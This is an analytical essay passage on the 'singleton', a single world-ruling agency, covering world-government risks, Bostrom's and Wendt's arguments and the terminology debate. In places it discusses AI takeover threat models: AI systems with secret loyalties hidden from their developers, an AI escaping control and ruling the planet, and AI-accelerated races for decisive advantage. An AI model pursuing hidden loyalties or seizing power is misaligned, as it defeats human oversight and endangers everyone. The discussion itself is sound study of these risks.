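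Work on this danger has grown since Tom Davidson and colleagues wrote about AI-enabled coups in 2025. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post that draws on their work, lists several mechanisms. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. They might have a secret loyalty, which is a goal, hidden from their developer or users, of helping some person or group. A regime might use AI to watch its opponents more closely. Or engineers might fully succeed in making an AI follow its owner's values, and those values might be bad.

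The post proposes auditing for secret loyalties, protecting training data from tampering, and limiting surveillance. Audits are most likely to work while there are several developers and governments, because outsiders can then examine a system whose makers have something to hide. The post also acknowledges that researchers have done little empirical work on the threat, so the case for taking it seriously still rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

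A related worry is that one state could close off space. In a podcast from Forethought, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss whether the United States could do this to its rivals and how the rivals might fight back, given that SpaceX's Starship rocket might give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. If Earth were united, only independent settlements in space could correct its mistakes from outside, and whoever controlled the launch sites could stop people from leaving to found them.

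The character of whoever seizes power matters more when nobody can remove them. *Reducing long term risks from malevolent actors*, by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, examines the personality traits that Hitler, Mao and Stalin seem to have shared, and notes that Stalin repeatedly turned on former comrades and friends. A permanent position of unlimited power would attract people like them.

### Too competent, or suicidal

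Robin Hanson has two separate worries about world government, and neither involves a tyrant.

One danger is that a singleton might work too well. Hanson assumed for years that any world government would be clumsy, unpopular and probably brief, since governments seem to become less competent as they grow. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers what would happen if his own invention succeeded. This is "futarchy", in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy might be very good at preventing rivals from appearing, even as its population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

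*Dangers of Competent Governance* explains the mechanism. Governments used to be bad at running most things, so competition ran them instead. Societies with harmful customs lost ground to others, which kept cultures fairly well adapted overall. A highly competent government could do without that competition, and its culture could then drift into dysfunction with nothing to check it. With many such governments, some would choose healthy goals and eventually prevail. Suppose ten regions each have an independent 30 per cent chance of adopting a custom that slowly destroys them. The chance that all ten do so is about six in a million, compared with 30 per cent for a single world government. Regions copy one another, so the real difference is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

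Hanson's view conflicts with the evolutionary argument for a singleton. Bostrom wants someone to be able to change which traits spread, because competition may reward joyless or unconscious ways of living. Hanson fears that power, because competition also weeds out fatal mistakes. Both could be right about different traits, and a singleton would have to know which traits to change and which to leave to competition.

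Hanson also worries that a world government might choose collective ruin. He compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. To last millions of years, a civilisation under a single government would need a far longer run of good moods, because one bad mood could destroy it.

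Some of Hanson's readers objected that, because of elections, a mood has to last for years before it controls government policy, and that opinion usually drifts back from extremes. One reader nevertheless applied a human suicide rate of 13.42 per 100,000 a year to a world government, which would give it a 98.7 per cent chance of surviving a century but only a 26 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand years. The rate for individuals has no known connection with the rate for governments, so this is not an estimate of the real danger.

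Two historical cases partly resemble a bad singleton. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because a prophecy promised that their dead would return, and tens of thousands starved. A minority refused to take part. In March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining infrastructure, but his minister Albert Speer and many local officials evaded the order. Dissent limited the damage in both cases, which is a reason to fear an institution whose machines would carry out any order.

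Another reader reversed the argument, saying that the most likely means of mass suicide today is a war between nuclear states, and that a world government would disarm them. A third replied that a world government would also have to arm whoever enforced its rules. They disagree about whether several hostile arsenals are more dangerous than a single unopposed one.

### A plan for studying the question

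The LessWrong post whose readers argued about fisheries also contains a plan for estimating how likely a world government is to become a tyranny. The plan deliberately sets a low standard for an acceptable outcome, which any democratic world government would meet, however inefficient, but a despotic one would not. The author expects people of nearly all moral views to prefer the democracy, but expects supporters of a libertarian or socialist paradise never to agree on a more ambitious standard.

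The plan starts with historical cases of democracies that became tyrannies, dictatorships that softened from within, and partial democracies that became fuller ones. It excludes popular revolutions because a world tyranny with modern surveillance could probably prevent them. Researchers would then build small models of particular processes, such as how power moves between institutions, fit them to some countries and test them on others.

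The author is fairly hopeful, based on an informal reading of the history. Dictatorships do not look very stable. Regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent change, and severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. Britain's many security cameras also do not seem to have brought the repression critics feared or the fall in crime supporters promised.

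These observations do not transfer easily to a singleton. Almost all the dictatorships that softened had freer neighbours, which Caplan says is why they softened. The British cameras operate in a country with courts, newspapers and elections. The author recognises part of the difficulty and suggests looking at isolated societies, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the heart of the Roman Empire in quiet times, or remote villages where everyone knows everyone's business. None of these was a large, isolated and recent democracy, which is the case that matters most, and the author admits that no good example of one exists.

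### A break-even comparison

Nobody can yet supply reliable probabilities, but a simple calculation shows which ones matter. Suppose a singleton has a 20 per cent chance of being bad and an 80 per cent chance of being good and permanently safe. A multipolar world instead runs a risk r of ruin in every century, so its chance of surviving ten centuries is (1 − r)^10. The two options are equal when

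(1 − r)^10 = 0.8

This gives r = 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2 per cent per century. If the risk in the multipolar world is higher than that, the singleton offers better odds.

One way to arrive at a figure like 20 per cent is to start from Caplan's estimate. His 5 per cent must equal the chance that a world government forms multiplied by the chance that it then becomes a lasting tyranny. Someone who accepts his figure and thinks a world government has a 25 per cent chance of forming must put the chance that it then becomes a lasting tyranny at 20 per cent. If they think it has a 50 per cent chance of forming, that figure falls to 10 per cent.

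The 2.2 per cent changes considerably with the assumptions. For the table, a good future counts as 1 and extinction as 0.

| Assumption changed | Break-even risk per century |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| The comparison covers 100 centuries instead of ten | 0.22% |
| A good singleton also has a 0.5% chance of going bad in each century | 2.7% |
| A bad singleton is half as good as a good future (0.5) | 1.0% |
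| A bad singleton is as bad as a good future is good (−1) | 5.0% |
| A bad singleton is four times as bad as a good future is good (−4) | 100% |

In the last case the singleton is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so any multipolar world with some chance of survival is better. A world that kept billions of people in misery for millions of years could be worse than extinction, and even a small chance of it could outweigh a large reduction in the chance of extinction.

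If the singleton is safe once founded, comparing the two over a longer period lowers the multipolar world's break-even risk per century, because that world has to survive every additional century. But if the singleton has a 0.5 per cent chance of going bad in each century, the break-even risk never falls below 0.5 per cent, however long the period. For people who care mainly about the very long run, the chance of a bad start therefore matters less than how likely the singleton is to go bad later.

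The calculation also leaves out the wars that might accompany a singleton's creation, and assumes that life in a surviving multipolar world is as good as life under a good singleton. It treats a singleton and a multipolar world as alternatives, although a multipolar world may itself end in a bad singleton if one power wins. It also uses a single known value for r. If r is instead equally likely to be 0 or 4.4 per cent, the average is still 2.2 per cent, but the chance of surviving ten centuries rises from 80 to about 82 per cent, because in half the cases there is no danger.

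### Safeguards and their enforcers

Supporters of a singleton reply that a well-designed one need not go bad. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies inside itself. People could then move from a failing region to a flourishing one, and reformers could copy what worked elsewhere. That would restore emigration, imported ideas and foreign examples in a milder form, and partly address Hanson's worry about lost variation.

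Internal diversity protects well against honest mistakes but much less against bad intentions, because the regions would keep their differences only as long as the centre allowed it. A ruler who wanted uniformity could start by closing the internal borders.

Constitutional limits are meant to prevent that, but two readers of Caplan's 2005 post disagreed about whether they could. Herb Kahler thought a carefully planned world constitution would divide power enough to hamper a would-be despot, who would also lack the usual excuse of a foreign enemy. James replied that governments already ignore their constitutional limits, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Kahler is right about the foreign enemy, but a despot could invent an internal one, as Stalin did with his "wreckers".

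Fixed terms have the same weakness. Roman dictators were supposed to step down after six months, until Julius Caesar became dictator for life. In 2018, China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the country's presidency. A term limit works when somebody with enough force, or enough influence over those who have it, will remove a leader who stays past the end of the term.

In a singleton, any check on those in power has to come from inside the system. One branch can restrain another, just as courts restrain presidents, as long as soldiers and officials obey the courts. But this is difficult to design. If the provinces have armies strong enough to overthrow a bad central government, they may also be able to break up a good one, and then the system lacks the supremacy that makes it a singleton. If their armies are too weak for that, they cannot enforce the constitution. The founders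 might split control of the armed forces so that no province could act alone but most of them together could. Even then, no outside power could oppose someone who won over a majority of the commanders.

AI might be a more dependable enforcer, like Assadi's treaty bots. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as a vote. Such machines might remove a president on the last day of the term even if the army objected. They would also enforce a badly drafted clause, so the founders would need to leave later generations a way to amend the rules, which a despot would try to use too.

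## Whether a singleton will form

People may not get to choose between a singleton and a multipolar world. According to the singleton hypothesis, Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not.

Bostrom sets no date, so the hypothesis fails only if something permanently prevents a singleton from forming. Suppose each century brings a 2 per cent chance that a singleton forms, a 1 per cent chance that intelligent life dies out, and a 1 per cent chance that the world becomes permanently divided, perhaps because defences become unbeatable. The chance that a singleton comes first is then 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 50 per cent. It would still be 50 per cent if all three chances were ten times smaller. Bostrom is in effect claiming that a singleton is more likely than extinction and permanent division combined.

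The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" also covers machines, so the hypothesis would be true if an AI escaped human control, killed everyone and ruled the planet.

Bostrom gives four reasons for his opinion: social units have grown larger, new technologies may make central control easier, one party may gain a decisive lead, and a catastrophe may persuade people that they need a singleton.

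### The trend towards larger units

Bostrom sees a trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to multinational organisations and regional alliances. He argues that if this trend continues, it leads to a singleton. In his talk *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), the political scientist Alexander Wendt described a similar trend, citing an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago, most of them tribes. It now has fewer than 200.

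A fall from 600,000 to 200 is about 11.6 halvings, or one every 430 years. At that pace, going from 200 states to one would take about 3,300 years. Wendt guesses that a world state will take 100 or 200 years, so he needs a reason to expect the process to speed up.

Lately the number has been rising. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up.

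The trend also depends on what one counts. Qing China governed more than a third of humanity around 1820, while India, the most populous state today, has about 18 per cent. Measured by the largest state's share of the world's population, the world has moved away from a single government over the past two centuries. Bostrom's list has a similar problem, because its later items differ in kind from the earlier ones. A city-state or a nation state has the final say over its own territory, but a regional alliance usually does not. Britain, for example, was able to leave the European Union by giving notice.

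Wendt thinks the break-up of empires supports his case. In his theory, conquered peoples eventually break away from a ruler who denies them equal standing, so only a union of equals can last. This reasonably explains why the European empires fell. But if mergers and break-ups both count in favour of the theory, it cannot be tested by counting states.

He also asks why merging would stop when two states were left. One answer is that states often unite against a common enemy. The American colonies united to fight Britain, and the south German states joined Prussia in a new empire during a war with France. The last two states on Earth would have no common enemy, and each might be able to deter the other indefinitely. The nearest example is the Cold War, in which two blocs faced each other for four decades before one of the leading states split into fifteen countries.

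### New technologies and catastrophes

Bostrom expects surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, artificial intelligence and better communication to make a singleton easier to form. A Roman emperor's orders could take weeks to reach the frontier, while a modern government's take less than a second.

His counterexample is cryptography. As more of life and the economy moves online, encryption may make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control. A government that cannot read messages or trace payments will have trouble finding conspirators and collecting taxes. But this obstacle matters much less for a decentralised singleton, and a determined government could get around encryption by putting cameras in the rooms where people type.

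Bostrom argues that support for a singleton could grow as people noticed problems that only a singleton could solve, and that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed this up, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. He adds that if a singleton would do more harm than good, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely.

The record since 1945 gives this argument only modest support. Covid-19 killed millions of people across the world, and governments responded by closing borders and hoarding protective equipment. In 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, but it expressly denies the organisation any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. A worse disaster might have changed more minds, but one terrible enough to make governments give up their armies might also destroy the wealth and trust they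 would need to build a replacement.

### Three theories of international relations

Scholars of international relations have their own reasons for expecting some kind of world authority. Jebari and Adler (2025) collect several of these reasons in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies. They examine whether the risk of human extinction will ever fall. Toby Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed the same each century, the chance of such a disaster within ten centuries would be 1 − (5/6)^10, or 84 per cent, and humanity could not expect a long future.

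Jebari and Adler argue that a "world system of governance" would lower the risk. They mean a set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. They find support for expecting one in three schools of thought:

- Realists hold that states put survival first because no one above them will protect them. After 1945, some realists concluded that nuclear weapons had made separate states too dangerous. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that the world faced either the destruction of civilisation or an empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.
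- Liberals, in the sense used in this field, expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war between states is practically impossible.
- Constructivists hold that ideas and identities shape what states want. Wendt belongs to this school.

The three schools agree less than this suggests. Daniel Deudney, whom Jebari and Adler count as a realist, opposes a world state that gathers all force into one body. He wants an institution in which nobody can use weapons of mass destruction unless several separate authorities consent. The liberals expect a union of states resembling the European Union. Both arrangements fit Jebari and Adler's definition, but a union that its members can leave is not a singleton, so their argument supports a weaker prediction than Bostrom's.

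Jebari and Adler discuss two objections from John Mearsheimer, a realist who thinks that competition between great powers will continue. One is that oceans make it too difficult for any state to conquer and hold distant regions. They reply that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones, satellites and cyber warfare have made distance less of an obstacle. They are right that distant places have become easier to strike, but ruling them is harder. The United States could reach any village in Afghanistan and still failed to keep a friendly government in power there.

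Mearsheimer's other objection is that international institutions reflect the interests of the powerful states behind them, so other states will not give up sovereignty to these institutions. Jebari and Adler note only that liberals dispute this. This is the more damaging objection, because Jebari and Adler's expectation that a world system will arrive within a few centuries relies on the liberal view. Their evidence is the growth of international institutions over the past 50 years and the rise in world trade from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. However, most of the rise in trade came before 2008, and heavy trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent war in 1914.

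### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Wendt (2003) makes a much bolder claim in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*. The claim attracted attention because of his influence; *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) calls him "perhaps now America's most influential IR theorist". Wendt defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Such a state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to existing countries. It could even let them keep their armies, but it would not be a singleton if those armies were strong enough to defy it.

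Wendt's theory relies on two pressures. One is military competition. A state that invents a better weapon gains an advantage, the others copy it, and war between equals becomes more destructive. Wendt does not think this is enough to produce a world state. He cites the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who pointed out that states with nuclear weapons can deter one another, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty.

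The other pressure is a desire for recognition, which Wendt takes from the German philosopher Hegel. To recognise people is to accept them as independent subjects with rights, and he thinks that individuals and groups want this badly enough to die for it. Recognition from someone you have enslaved is worth little, because you do not respect the person giving it. The only stable arrangement in the long run is therefore one in which everyone recognises everyone else. Wendt describes five stages on the way there:

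1. In a system of states, nobody recognises anybody, and any state may conquer another. Equal rivals eventually wear each other out and agree to coexist.
2. In a society of states, governments accept one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars. Their citizens grow less willing to die in them.
3. In a world society, states settle disputes peacefully. No state has to help the victim if a new aggressor appears.
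4. Under collective security, every state defends every other. The arrangement is voluntary, so a great power can abandon it.
5. In a world state, a common authority enforces recognition, and nobody can opt out.

Wendt admits that the step from the fourth stage to the fifth is the hardest to justify, because people and states have little reason to go further if collective security already gives them the recognition they want. He answers that the system remains unstable until somebody can hold the great powers to account. In the 2015 talk, he added a moral argument. Supporters of democracy believe that power should be accountable to the people it affects, yet Iraqis had no say when the United States invaded their country in 2003. He thinks a world of democracies would find this contradiction increasingly hard to defend. But many democracies have long tolerated such contradictions without much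 discomfort.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little except death is beyond the power of free will and social construction. If people make the international system through their ideas and choices, as constructivists believe, they can also choose to keep separate states. Wendt had tried to allow for this by writing that human choices affect the route and the speed, and that the world may go backwards for a time, but that every arrangement other than a world state eventually breaks down.

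This answer makes his theory very hard to test. In 2015 he said that the world now considered trying to conquer another state completely illegitimate, and he expected the European Union to consolidate further, perhaps soon in defence. Britain voted to leave the Union the following year, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A supporter can call both events temporary setbacks. Without a date by which a singleton should form, or a limit on the size of a setback, nothing that happens this century could count decisively against the theory.

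Wendt also compares such processes to the growth of a kitten, which will become a cat unless disease or death intervenes. That exception matters because humanity has nuclear weapons and might destroy itself at the second stage, even if every surviving world ends in a world state.

### The route through a decisive strategic advantage

A singleton could also form much faster if one party gained a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of this scenario that many people in the AI industry now discuss. One developer's AI systems become able to do AI research themselves, which accelerates progress and puts the developer far ahead of its competitors. The developer uses its lead to build weapons that can easily disable all opponents. It could then stop every other AI project and make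 its position permanent.

The acceleration turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose one project is six months ahead when its machines take over the research and make progress ten times as fast. By the time the second project reaches the same point, the first has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If the second then speeds up in the same way, it follows the same path six months behind. The leader must therefore use its advantage while a six-month lead still matters, or prevent the second project from catching up.

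A fast gain would produce a singleton only if it also overcame rivals' defences. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would have to undermine the nuclear deterrent. However capable its AI is, a country does not dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities.

The leader must also be willing to act. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that human organisations might hold back because they are satisfied with less than everything, unsure that the attempt would work, or unable to agree among themselves. He thinks these restraints would affect an AI less. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* accepts this but argues that an AI with several different goals might not find world domination the best way to achieve them.

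That dissertation also questions whether a breakthrough would bring power quickly enough. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. During such an interval, rivals can work from the same published science. They also need only enough strength to resist the leader, while the leader needs enough to control them all. Some may be working in secret, and the leader cannot disable a project it does not know about. Progress may also slow down for those in front, which would let the others catch up.

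These are good reasons to doubt that the first superintelligence would automatically rule the world. They are weaker if the gain in capability is very fast, because seven years of ordinary work might then take a few months. The dissertation argues only that competition between several AIs is a real possibility and might last a significant time, not for ever, so Bostrom's hypothesis could still be true.

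### Rivals who fight back

Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could do great harm if the opponents have significant power of their own, and that trying to prevent one could also do harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to try to prevent one anyway. If a state came close to a "strategic monopoly", complete control over its rivals, the others would see a threat to their survival whether that state kept control of its AI or lost it. They would sabotage the project before it succeeded, covertly if possible and by attacking its data centres if necessary.

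Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large data centres are easy to find and difficult to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers might still get in. They recommend that states make their threats clear, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

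Their historical examples do not all support them. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments may hesitate again if the danger is uncertain and an attack could start a war. They must also notice the danger in time, which would be difficult if the decisive advance were a better algorithm running in a data centre that looked the same as before. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff may postpone superintelligence, so it could delay a singleton without ruling one out.

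Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs behind calls for the United States to race for superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a reason to attack before it is finished. A system able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, a handful of people would have overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. Secrecy does not solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the research may decide to attack.

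The two authors conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too, whereas in the earlier arms race, racing was better whatever the rival did.

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. But this threshold depends heavily on what happens to the loser. If a state that holds back alone gets −100 instead of 0, because it ends up at its rival's mercy, p has to be above about 93 per cent. Governments that fear that outcome will need very good inspections before they trust each other that much.

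The argument shows that a race would be unwise on the racers' own assumptions, but governments may still race. A race might produce a singleton that none of the racers wanted, if an AI escaped and took over. If the states cooperated instead, an inspection system that no country could leave or defy might itself grow into a singleton.

### How long anyone stays ahead

In recent years, no AI developer has held the lead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the technology, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026.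 The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

The leads have often been narrow as well as short. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released just over three months later, 144.6. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so two points is about seven weeks of progress. The two models' margins of error overlap, so some changes of lead may not reflect a real difference. Followers with far fewer resources are also not far behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

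These figures suggest that no company yet has a lead that would let it dominate the others. The fast route therefore depends heavily on a future acceleration. A seven-week lead is worth little at the present pace, but at ten times that pace it would be worth well over a year of present progress.

The figures also describe companies' models and test scores, while a decisive strategic advantage concerns military power. The lead can pass between two American companies without changing the balance between the United States and China. A developer may have a stronger model it has not released. The figures also don't help predict whether states will merge over several centuries, or what governments would agree to after a nuclear war.

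## "Singleton" as a replacement for "world government"

Less than three months after Bostrom described the singleton to the mailing list in September 1998, another member proposed a different name for it. In three short messages over nine days, list members disputed whether "singleton" named something new or only made an old idea easier to accept.

### Three messages from 1998

Bostrom had suggested that a singleton might let everyone pursue their own goals without coercion. Peter McCluskey replied that "noncoercive world government" was an appropriate name for this. He agreed that "noncoercive" and "government" sound odd together, and wrote that the oddness probably reflected the difficulty of satisfying all of Bostrom's desires.

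Governments tax and imprison people. If a world authority does these things, it is coercive. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how it would stop a colony from joining the wasteful race for space that Bostrom wanted a singleton to prevent. This tension is obvious in McCluskey's term, "world government", but not in "singleton". McCluskey called it difficult, not impossible, to prevent the race without coercion, so he left Bostrom room to show how a singleton might do it.

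Bostrom tried to do so the same day, with his example of computerised minds that physically cannot harm one another. He added that no group could forcibly stop another from setting up a special community by consent. He prefaced the example by saying that freedom from coercion does not mean having every desire satisfied. This seems to misread McCluskey, whose "your desires" most naturally meant the features that Bostrom wanted a singleton to have.

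The example is still a good answer, because a rule that nobody can break needs no threats or prisons to enforce it. But Bostrom conceded a lot by choosing it. His singleton still decides what people may do to each other, so it still governs. The example also works only where somebody has programmed the surroundings. People with bodies can hit each other, so a singleton that ruled over them would need police or a substitute for police. In programmed surroundings, a mind that disliked the rules could not break them, and could change them only if the programmers had allowed for it.

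On 8 December Hanson (1998) suggested that Bostrom meant what economists call Pareto optimality, or a lack of "market and government failures". An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A market failure is an avoidable loss from private dealings, as when a factory's smoke costs its neighbours more than a filter would cost the factory. A government failure is an avoidable loss that the government causes. Hanson wrote that in a world with neither, one could describe the whole system as optimizing something, instead of as a set of agents in conflict.

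The arms race between countries A and B shows what this would include. If both race, each gets 1, which is not Pareto optimal because each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Mutual restraint is Pareto optimal, but so is the outcome in which A races and B doesn't. A then gets 4 and B gets 0, and any change that helps B leaves A worse off. One can even describe that outcome as maximizing a total score in which a point for A counts more than three times as much as a point for B.

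Hanson's version removes the government and the rest of the structure from the idea. It would include a world of independent states that never missed a chance to help each other, but exclude a world government that wasted money. The 2006 definition moved back towards McCluskey by including the powers to defeat any threat, collect taxes and allocate territory, which people ordinarily expect a government to have.

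### Breadth and neutrality

Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. In his usage, a singleton has only one agency that no higher authority can overrule. The word leaves open what kind of agency that is.

He says he uses the term because it is broader than "world government". Some of the structures he wanted to cover, such as a self-enforcing moral code, are not governments.

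Another argument for "singleton" is that it carries less ideological baggage than "world government". Bostrom doesn't give this reason in his 2006 paper or in his 1998 messages on the definition, so anyone who says he chose the word to sound less political is guessing. The argument could still be right about how people react to the two terms.

Bostrom comes closest to this when he warns readers not to assume that a singleton would have the faults they associate with bureaucracy, such as being rigid, unimaginative and inefficient, or tending to micromanage and expand its own powers. But his point is that some singletons would not resemble large human bureaucracies. He says that others would have these faults, and later in the paper he adds that extra layers of bureaucracy would be a substantial drawback of some singletons.

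Breadth and a friendly tone are separate advantages in a term. "Total world control" would cover machines and moral codes as well as governments, but it would frighten people. "World community" sounds friendly, but a speaker could use it to mean only an ordinary world government. For a world parliament with an army, "world government" is a more exact term than "singleton", which is broader.

### Three questions about a loaded term

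Americans who want to abolish the estate tax, a tax on the property of people who have died, often call it the "death tax". That name makes it sound like a punishment for dying, and listeners can guess from it how the speaker votes.

A term is loaded if it evokes stronger feelings, or suggests more about the speaker, than its literal meaning justifies. To judge how loaded a term is, one can ask what it applies to, what feelings it evokes, and what listeners infer about the person who uses it. The last two columns of the table are judgments about common English usage, mainly in Britain and the United States, not survey results.

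| Term | What it applies to | Feelings it tends to evoke | What listeners may infer about the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Any single decision-making agency at the highest level, including a machine or a shared moral code | Few in people who have never met it; unease in people who connect it with AI | Reads philosophy or follows debates about AI |
| World government | One political authority over all humanity, with the organs of a state | Hope of peace in some people, fear of tyranny in others | Has a political programme |
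| One-world government | The same as "world government" | Alarm | Opposes it, and may believe that a secret group is planning it |
| Global governance | Rules across borders without an authority above states | Very little, except distrust in people who prize national sovereignty | Works for international organisations or studies them |
| World federation | A world government whose member states keep many of their powers | Optimism, with a flavour of the 1940s | Sympathises with the old campaigns for world peace |

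"World government" and "one-world government" are the clearest pair, since they refer to the same thing and differ only in the last two columns. The difference is fairly recent. In 1943 the American politician Wendell Willkie called his best-selling plea for international cooperation *One World*, and he meant the phrase to be inspiring.

"Global governance" is the mildest of the five, but it is a bad substitute for "singleton" because it describes a world with no authority above states. The EA Forum reasonably lists it as a related entry to its article on the singleton. Using it as a synonym, though, would mislead people more than saying "singleton" would, because listeners would think they understood. "World federation" is a bad substitute because it excludes a world state run entirely from one capital and includes a loose union that any member can leave.

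"Singleton" provokes little bad feeling, mainly because so few people have heard it. That is an advantage in a discussion, but it might not last through a public campaign.

### Looking at the structure before taking sides

The argument for a neutral word is that it lets people work out what an arrangement would be like before they decide whether they support it. Someone who has spent years opposing world government may stop listening when they hear that phrase, but might be willing to consider whether any single agency could safely hold the power to ban a weapon.

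Something similar happened in an online debate ten years after the first dispute. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson (2008) warned that careless talk of a "total war" over a new technology could bring one about, because others might take it as evidence of how the speaker meant to behave and get ready to fight. Yudkowsky objected to the label, calling the scenario "winner take all" and saying it did not imply any military conflict. Hanson answered that if everything is at stake, it doesn't really matter whether the winners shoot you or just starve you.

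Yudkowsky then replied to Hanson in the post *Singletons Rule OK*, where he proposed calling a technology winner-take-all if it tends to give one party the option of becoming a singleton. His examples of singletons were a superintelligence with nanotechnology it had not shared, a federated world government with its own military, and a sort of operating system for the galaxy with a master account controlled by an 80 per cent majority vote. He stressed that this definition was not a moral stance. It left open whether the party would take up the option, and whether it would hurt anyone if it did.

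Hanson agreed that it was not obvious people would reject a singleton if they could choose the sort they wanted, but he worried about the war that might be necessary to create one. The change of vocabulary helped show that part of the disagreement was about how a singleton would be created, which the phrase "total war" had made hard to separate from the singleton itself. "World government" would have worked less well, because a superintelligence with exclusive technology is not a government in the ordinary sense.

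The new word did not clear up everything. Hanson pointed out that if "winner-take-all" now described a result, they needed other terms for the features of technology that might produce it. Both men already knew Bostrom's idea, which helped, and one conversation between two specialists is not much evidence that the word would calm a general audience.

Leaving out contentious details can also keep a discussion calm, and this works just as well if the name "world government" is kept. The LessWrong post *Singleton* declines to discuss whether a world government should be completely transparent, have American-style freedom of speech or let people own guns, partly because the debate would soon degenerate. It also argues that such features often make no difference to the decision. Suppose a world government would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a lasting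 tyranny would be as bad as such a catastrophe. If the chance of tyranny is 3 per cent with transparency and 6 per cent without it, the government is worth creating either way. If the chances are 12 and 20 per cent, it is not worth creating even with transparency. Transparency affects the choice only if one figure is below 10 per cent and the other is above it.

### The charge of euphemism

Critics consider "singleton" a euphemism for "world government" because it lets people discuss forming one without mentioning that somebody would have to disarm or overpower every army on Earth.

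The first paragraph of Bostrom's 2006 paper lists a singleton's powers, including the power to prevent internal threats and the power to tax. The word becomes misleading when people repeat it without that list. Writers can check for this by replacing the word with the powers it implies. If an audience likes the sentence "we should work towards a singleton" but recoils from "we should work towards an authority that can defeat anyone who resists it", then it approved of the first sentence only because of the wording.

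Yudkowsky did not think a gentler word would settle his quarrel with Hanson. Hanson had apologised if his language offended, and explained that a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded to him like a declaration of total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that this was not a matter of finding "an appropriate euphemism". He thought the description was false, because his project had not attacked anybody and he was happy to cooperate with the world whenever he went to the supermarket.

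Hanson answered that a person who steps on an ant may not be trying very hard, but to an ant that understood what was happening, it might seem like total war. The same could be true of a singleton and the people under it. People who expect to design a singleton may find the technical term accurate, while those who would have to live under it may want a word that conveys the harm it could do to them.

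He also had a more practical concern that if new AIs cannot in fact take over easily, projects that announce a plan to take over could cause serious conflict for nothing. A milder word would not remove this danger for long, because rivals can look up what it means.

"Singleton" is harder for ordinary readers to look up because the word has several unrelated meanings. In programming it is a kind of object that a program creates only once, in obstetrics it is a baby born without a twin, and in bridge it is the only card a player holds in a suit. People who cannot follow a discussion cannot object to it, which matters little for most academic jargon but a great deal for a plan that would affect everyone.

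### Defending one sense and urging another

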